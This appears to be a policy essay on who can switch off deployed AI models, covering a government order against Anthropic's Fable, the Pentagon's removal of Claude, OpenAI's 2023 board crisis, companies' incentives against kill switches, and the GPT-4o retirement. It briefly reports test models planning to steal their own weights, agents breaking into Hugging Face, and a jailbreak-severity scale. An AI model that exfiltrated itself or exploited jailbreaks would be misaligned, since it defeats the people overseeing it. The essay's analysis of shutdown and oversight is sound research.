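The US government had already decided not to accept this kind of dependence itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum, issued the week before the order, that directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments had no such assurance about Mythos. Even if the order was lawful, it had little legitimacy for them,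 because nobody had told them why it was necessary or when it would end.

### Acting fast and giving reasons

A government sometimes has to act before it can prove its case. If Amazon's finding had been as serious as officials believed, anyone with an account could have used Fable to get dangerous hacking tools, and attackers could have kept using them throughout a month of hearings. Christakis criticizes how the government acted but thinks European authorities would have come under the same pressure after a credible warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was scathing about this order but still argues in *The Once and Future Fable 3* that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline. Judged on speed alone, the order worked, since the models were down about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter.

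The case against the order is that it came with no standard, no published reasons and no independent review. Officials told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration, but they did not define the level. That test also concerns a model's capability, whereas the complaint about Fable was that its safeguards had failed. A developer could not have worked out from these statements what would get its own model shut down. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to write a proper framework.

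A mistaken shutdown can also do harm after the model is back online, because customers who lost it overnight have a reason to look for alternatives. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, describes the trade-off in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. If the government controls too little, adversaries get the technology, but if it controls too much, foreign customers buy from someone else or build their own, as he says happened with communications satellites and encryption.

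Most of these objections are compatible with stopping the models quickly. The urgency on Friday did not prevent the government from publishing its reasons on Monday, or from asking someone outside the dispute to examine the evidence that week. A reviewer with Amazon's report and access to a few other models could have run the comparison Anthropic ran. Members of Congress have since proposed a statutory shutdown power with a defined standard.

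Anthropic had itself called for the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments. It repeated this in its statement on the night of the shutdown, asking for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before Lutnick's letter, compared frontier models to airplanes. He proposed that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

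The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the shutdown on Amodei's "fear mongering" and said that one reaps what one sows. This overlooks that Amodei had asked for a power that depends on an outside assessment, while Lutnick used one that did not. Still, it is fair to ask how long an outside assessment of Amazon's report would have taken, and whether Fable should have stayed online in the meantime.

An assessor would also have needed some way to say how bad a jailbreak is. No agreed measure existed in June, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Going by Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique, it would probably have scored as follows:

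| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Users can do things that other available tools cannot | Low, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, if Anthropic is right that it was narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the result into an attack takes little effort | Unclear: the request was simple, but only one result included code for an exploit |
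| Discoverability | Others can easily find the technique | High, since it amounted to asking for flaws to be fixed |

A scale like this would have made the argument on June 12 more precise, but might not have ended it. Amodei could have pointed to the first two rows and Bessent to the last. Somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts and what score justifies a shutdown. So far the companies are drafting the scale, and Anthropic proposes to use it to guide its own responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately, which may or may not include taking a model offline.

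### OpenAI gets a request

The government held back the next frontier model without sending another letter. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began the limited release the next day with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

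This was a pause rather than a shutdown. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, although Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. An executive order Trump signed on June 2 rules out mandatory licenses for releasing AI models. When the limits ended on July 8, a White House official insisted that the administration had not approved anything: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

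The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic turn down a request in the afternoon and receive an order the same evening. A person familiar with the events had told Axios in June that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk defying the White House. One use of the export power seems to have given later requests much of the force of an order.

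OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. The government's limits had applied only to customers, so they did not cover the internal tests in which agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11.

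## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: when seller and buyer disagree about use

In February 2026, more than three months before the export order, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The military kept using it for months because it relied on Claude and had no replacement ready.

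### The deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, and that fall it asked the company to drop every restriction on use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two that had always been in the military's terms, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

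On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that one threat treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

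The Pentagon maintained that it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The dispute was over who would decide whether it could, if it ever wanted to.

Trump issued his order about an hour before the deadline. Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the military and other heavy users got six months, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which the government had declared a danger, but that the company would keep serving the Department for up to six months.

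In early March, Hegseth formally applied the label under two procurement laws. The Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Copies that Anthropic could not reach

Anthropic can cut off ordinary customers, as it did in June to all users of two models. It could not do this to Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, on the military's classified networks. Defense contractors run those copies on servers with no outside connection. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* quotes testimony from Anthropic's head of public sector business that the company has "no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model." The government offered no contrary evidence, and by August it had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic had a back door.

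The contract prohibited the two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the military did with Claude. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring feature could not block anything. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else, and could then have complained of a breach of contract.

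Anthropic could withhold the next version of its model. A model without updates keeps working but falls behind its rivals, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered this a serious problem. In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic also decides how to train each new version, and so how it will behave. This gives Anthropic real power, but that power takes effect over months, and the buyer can test a new version before installing it.

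Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, feared that Anthropic might suddenly make its software stop working. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised "material doubts" about this by questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Anthropic could not have stopped the copies of Claude already on the classified network, but the contractors hosting them could have.

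### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military was using Maven, a Palantir system that included Claude, to find and rank targets in Iran. The six-month phase-out allowed this use of Claude.

It probably did not break Anthropic's terms either. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude summarized information for people and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Fortune (2026) had reported that the contract also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, which might have covered targeting, but no such ban appears in the California court's account of the military terms.

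One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

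His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic has no direct view of how the military uses Claude. Any shutdown starts with someone noticing a problem, and here the developer could not do that. The people who could were in the Defense Department and at its contractors, and they were using the system to fight a war.

### Seven months to leave

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another on a classified network is simple. Most of the work is in adapting what people have built around the model. Engineers must rework each connection separately, and the new model needs security approval before it can access a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." Staff must also learn the new model's typical errors, and she worried that they would keep checking for Claude's instead.

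OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. But in June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, about a month after the 180 days ran out, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

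Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact, though he has an obvious interest in reassuring his customer. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Department now buys from several developers, so the next one to refuse a use will have much less leverage than Anthropic had in February.

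### Two labels and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and one of the labels on March 26, and ruled against all three in August. The law behind that label concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would. She concluded that the government was unlawfully punishing the company for its public criticism of the government. The Department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after Hegseth's announcement, writing "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all."

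The ruling did not protect Anthropic's sales. Lin (2026) had specified in March that the Department did not have to use Claude and could move to other providers.

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other label. In April, three judges declined to suspend it, reasoning that a financial loss to one company weighed less than having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (*Order*, 2026). On September 25, they upheld the label by two votes to one. This label rests on a broader 2018 law, which the majority read as covering any person who might manipulate a product to keep it from functioning, whatever the motive. The label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department but lets them use it for other customers.

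Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case. Until the full court rules otherwise, the Department may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term.

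### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president whose forces misuse a tool but did not elect Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as insisting that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a software company's response. Anthropic denies wanting any role in operations and says it offered contract language to that effect.

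The best reply is that a government does not lose its authority over the armed forces when one company declines to sell it something. It can buy elsewhere, and Amodei acknowledged its right to do so. "Lawful" may also be a weak standard where the law is out of date. Amodei gives the example that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which was impractical to do by hand.

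Anthropic's argument is strongest on weapons. Amodei wrote that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and a manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason not to sell it for uses where failure kills people.

Anthropic's case on surveillance is weaker. It worried that Claude might collect more than its users intended, but its main objection was that the law permits too much surveillance. That is a question for Congress, and training a good model gives a company no special standing to answer it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds a practical objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that the military cannot make plans that depend on a critical supplier if that supplier reserves control over lawful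 uses.

Thayer's objection depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. If the military has several comparable models, a refusal does it little harm and the company is only declining a sale. If it has only one, as in February, a refusal comes close to the veto that Hegseth complained of. Even then, the remedy is to find a second supplier, which the Department could do without punishing the first.

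### "Three shutdown mechanisms in nine days"

In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim argues that three shutdown mechanisms (a corporate refusal, a presidential ban and a military transition order) were activated within nine days during the dispute, and that none held because the system changed providers and carried on.

| Step | What it was meant to stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal, February 26 | Two uses of Claude | Anthropic kept its limits, and the Department turned to other suppliers |
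| Trump's order, February 27 | All federal use, with six months' grace for the military | The Treasury and other agencies began dropping Claude; a court blocked the order on March 26 |
| The Pentagon's removal order, early March | All use in the Department within 180 days | The Department finished about a month late |

None of these steps was meant to switch Claude off within nine days, and Anthropic had offered to keep supplying it for as long as necessary. Claude's continued use in March therefore doesn't show that a shutdown failed. The military had stopped using it by October. Rivals took months to replace it, although OpenAI had a contract by the end of the nine days.

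Kim is right that stopping one supplier's model does not stop the activity. When Maven stopped using Claude, ChatGPT and Grok took its place, so anyone who objected to AI in targeting gained nothing.

Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect on the two uses themselves. OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added protections against surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. How much those protections restrain the Pentagon depends on their wording and on whether OpenAI can see more of a classified network than Anthropic could.

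Kim's explanation is that people grow attached to AI systems through use and lose the ability to keep them off. The evidence comes from surveys of 301 American adults and 234 students in Singapore, and none of it concerns soldiers or procurement. A simpler explanation for the Pentagon's behavior is that it wanted the capability and several companies were willing to sell it. By Michael's account, Pentagon staff don't seem to have been especially attached to Claude. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better."

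## OpenAI's board, November 2023: formal authority inside a company

The disputes over Fable and Claude were between Anthropic and the US government, but an earlier one took place inside OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. Although the board was removing an executive rather than shutting down a model, some writers compared the episode to a failed off switch because the directors had the right to dismiss him but could not make their decision last.

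### The board's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI wrote at the time that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of its charter. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The directors could therefore lawfully make a decision that cost investors a great deal of money.

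The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Altman had told Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

The board did not run OpenAI from day to day, so its main power over any model was to replace the person who did. After three resignations earlier in 2023, it had six members: Altman; the chairman, Greg Brockman; OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Without Brockman, a majority against Altman needed all four of the other directors.

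### Five days

Altman learned of his dismissal minutes before it took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

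Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, including Microsoft, the largest, and Thrive Capital, which was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Murati also worked to bring Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but on Sunday they instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

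Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quotes the letter, in which the signatories said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman.

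The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature was genuine, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. The investors were still trying to bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

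The employees also alleged that the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This may have been a fair reading of the directors' duties, which were to the mission and not to the company's survival. But Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the argument. If the staff moved, they would go on building the same kind of models for an ordinary company, with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have lost their authority over the work without stopping it.

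The directors gave way late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

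### Whether safety was the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected its decision to destabilize the company.

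Former directors gave safety more weight. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the new board cited WilmerHale's findings to counter the former directors.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The old board may have had no particular dangerous model in mind but still worried that it couldn't trust what Altman said about any of the company's models. A board of part-time outsiders knows little about such models beyond what executives choose to report. If it can't trust those reports, it can't know when to order a stop. But the directors never made this case in public while it could have helped them.

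### How far the off-switch comparison holds

On November 19, Roko (2023) described the dismissal in *Why can't you just turn it off?* as an attempt to "turn off" OpenAI's push toward smarter-than-human AI, and concluded that "the AI won". That conclusion was a little premature, since the board hired Shear the same day. Roko also attributed to the directors a motive that WilmerHale did not find. Roko's more general argument, which does not depend on their motive, is that people won't want to stop an AI system while it is making them money and the danger looks small, and that by the time the danger is obvious, the system may be too powerful to stop.

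*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after the crisis, makes the comparison more carefully by setting aside whether Altman deserved to go. The board pushed the button and it worked, but other people then pressured the board into "unpushing" it. The essay also repeats a rumor that three directors had long wanted to act and hurried once they had Sutskever's vote because they feared he would change his mind. Sutskever did change his mind within three days.

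The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in minutes, but keeping him out required the cooperation of employees, investors and Microsoft. The case is a good comparison for an AI shutdown on this one point, since a shutdown can also fail if the people who run the servers disagree with it and restart the model.

In other respects, stopping a model is easier. OpenAI could not operate without most of its 770 employees, whereas a few engineers can take a model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable within five hours of receiving the government's letter. A model also cannot take a job elsewhere. But another company may be running a copy. The essay points out that Microsoft ran GPT-4 on its own systems, so OpenAI's board would have needed Microsoft's help to withdraw it completely.

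A reader of the essay objected that it had the story "exactly backwards". In the reader's account, people at first gave the board the benefit of the doubt, assuming that Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when no reason emerged. An off switch would then work as long as whoever used it had a good reason. This is probably right about 2023. A specific account of what Altman had concealed might have kept the support of Sutskever, or at least some of the staff. But reasons for stopping an AI system may be uncertain, or too dangerous to publish, and a decision-maker who cannot persuade people needs some means of making them comply. The Fable order held for nearly three weeks with almost no explanation because Lutnick could threaten penalties, which OpenAI's directors could not do.

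### Why a company might not use its own switch

OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman, but a company's leaders may never even try to shut down a dangerous product. As Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall in September 2026, incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch".

Revenue is the obvious reason. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. Revenue was up 45 percent from the previous quarter, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, did not consider that good growth. The company has also committed to $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Presumably it will owe most of that money whether or not its models are running.

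A company also bears the whole cost of a shutdown but only part of the harm it prevents. Suppose engineers think there is a 2 percent chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage in the coming week. The expected damage is $2 billion. If taking the model offline for that week costs $1.3 billion, roughly a week of Anthropic's revenue, society is better off if the company shuts it down. But a company that would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage compares $1.3 billion with $200 million and leaves the model running.

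If the company stops the model, 49 times out of 50 the shutdown will have prevented nothing, and customers will call it a false alarm. In the fiftieth case it will have prevented a disaster, but nobody will be able to see that. The essay illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986 despite engineers' warnings, killing everyone aboard. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have proved the engineers right.

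Competition gives even conscientious executives an argument for delaying a shutdown. When a company withdraws a model, many of its customers move to a rival whose model may be just as dangerous, so the company loses business and the shutdown protects few people. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it does not plan to slow down alone.

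Employees also have money at stake. Senior staff at OpenAI stood to receive millions of dollars each from the share sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk. Nobody can tell from the letter how many signed for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. But engineers are the most likely to notice that a model is dangerous, and paying them in shares gives them a reason to hope the model is harmless.

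The evidence will often allow them to think so. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, companies have repeatedly seen models in tests plan to steal their own weights, and each time dismissed it on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Either reason may be correct in a given case, but one of them is nearly always available. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar excuse for letting the hacking test continue on June 27.

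People who delay a decision can lose the chance to make it. In 2022, NASA had its Artemis I moon rocket on the launch pad in Florida as a storm approached. Moving it indoors would have set back the schedule considerably, so managers kept rereading the forecast and persuading themselves that the winds would stay within limits. By the time it was clear that a hurricane was forming, it was too late to move the rocket. The managers had only ever decided to wait for the next forecast, which probably looked reasonable each time, and nobody had decided to leave the rocket outside in a hurricane. An AI company that keeps ordering one more test can lose its chance to decide in the same way.

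The essay's remedy is to give the decision to someone outside the company, with clear criteria and regular rehearsals. The role is modeled on the range safety officer, who has no stake in the mission's success and decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a different change, which would apply to training rather than to models in use. A company would have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ambiguous evidence would then count in favor of stopping rather than continuing. OpenAI is still working on a framework to put this into practice.

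### OpenAI's structure today

OpenAI reorganized on October 28, 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time. Formally, the Foundation's directors could still do what the board did in 2023.

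The Foundation now has much more money at stake. It received 26 percent of OpenAI Group in the reorganization, and Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that this stake is worth close to $200 billion. The agreements with the attorneys general require directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The old operating agreement put the mission first in every decision.

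The two boards also have almost the same members. All the Foundation's directors were to sit on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements called for a second Foundation-only director within a year, and OpenAI had not named one after ten months. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

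This committee comes closest to having the power to unplug a system. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that people inside a company can slow it down, though delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product that customers already depend on.

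OpenAI has not published the wording that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a "safety and security" decision. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives decide first. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees the result. OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before the reorganization, so it does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026 the company added a second framework to satisfy California and EU law. Not For Private Gain points out that the second framework omits the promise to stop developing a model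 that reaches the highest risk threshold. California can penalize OpenAI for violating the second framework, but apparently not for breaking that promise.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic set out who controls it when it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares that carry no right to profits.

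Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's board. Four of the Trust's five seats are filled, by Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this membership makes the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

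A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the company votes the share in the same proportions as public shareholders vote theirs. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders' ordinary shares amount to about a tenth of Anthropic. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

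Public shareholders therefore can't outvote a founder who wants to take a profitable model offline, or force a reluctant one to do it. Amazon and Google, which hold mostly nonvoting shares, can't either. The trustees could do either only by choosing directors willing to overrule management, which is probably too slow for an emergency. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's founders and staff would have a legal way to defeat their board, which OpenAI's staff could do only by threatening to leave.

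| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board | The Trust chooses most, the founders' share the rest |
| Financial stake | Independent directors held no equity | The Foundation received 26 percent | The Trust's share has no right to profits; the founders own about a tenth |
| Direct power over a model | None short of replacing the chief executive | A Foundation committee can halt a release | The Trust acts only through the directors it elects |
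| Who can reverse the decision | Nobody by law; staff and investors did it by pressure | Nobody outside the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

### Who may withdraw a running model

None of this settles who inside a company may take a model offline once people are using it. Perez found that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not provide for halting a running model, so they presumably don't name anyone to order it. Two actual decisions give a little more information. According to David Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive decided not to withdraw Fable. At OpenAI, incident responders ended the July tests.

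Mark Zuckerberg holds controlling votes at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Regardless of its safety framework, either company's board would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's was in 2023 if it wanted to withdraw a model against the founder's wishes, because the founder could lawfully replace the directors.

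## The retirement of GPT-4o: what users and the public can stop

OpenAI's staff and investors overturned a decision of its board in 2023. In August 2025, its customers also overturned a company decision, the removal of a model called GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the model again about six months later.

### Two withdrawals

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI changed course within 24 hours because so many paying customers complained. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that the model came back "within days", so OpenAI may have announced the reversal before restoring access.

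OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026). Subscribers did not get it back entirely, because ChatGPT could still switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in September 2025.

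On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but did not give an absolute number. That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT on a given day. If the figure includes people with free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was higher.

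This time OpenAI did not give way, although *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement. The hashtag was new in August, so the counts may understate the first protest. Still, OpenAI was in a much stronger position in February. It had adjusted the newer models in response to the complaints, most people had switched to them, and the rest had two weeks' notice. In August it had faced many paying customers who had lost a familiar product overnight.

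Neither withdrawal switched GPT-4o off completely. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, though on February 17 OpenAI removed the version that matched the one in ChatGPT.

### Why users objected

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

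Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used a language model to sort the posts. The percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked only how the model sorted users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could give two), 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement.

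Both collections come from a small, vocal group. Lai's draws on 381 accounts and Wu's on 6,270 accounts that wrote about ten posts each. OpenAI's reversal therefore doesn't show that most users wanted GPT-4o back. A company may give way to a minority of users if they are paying customers and doing so costs it little.

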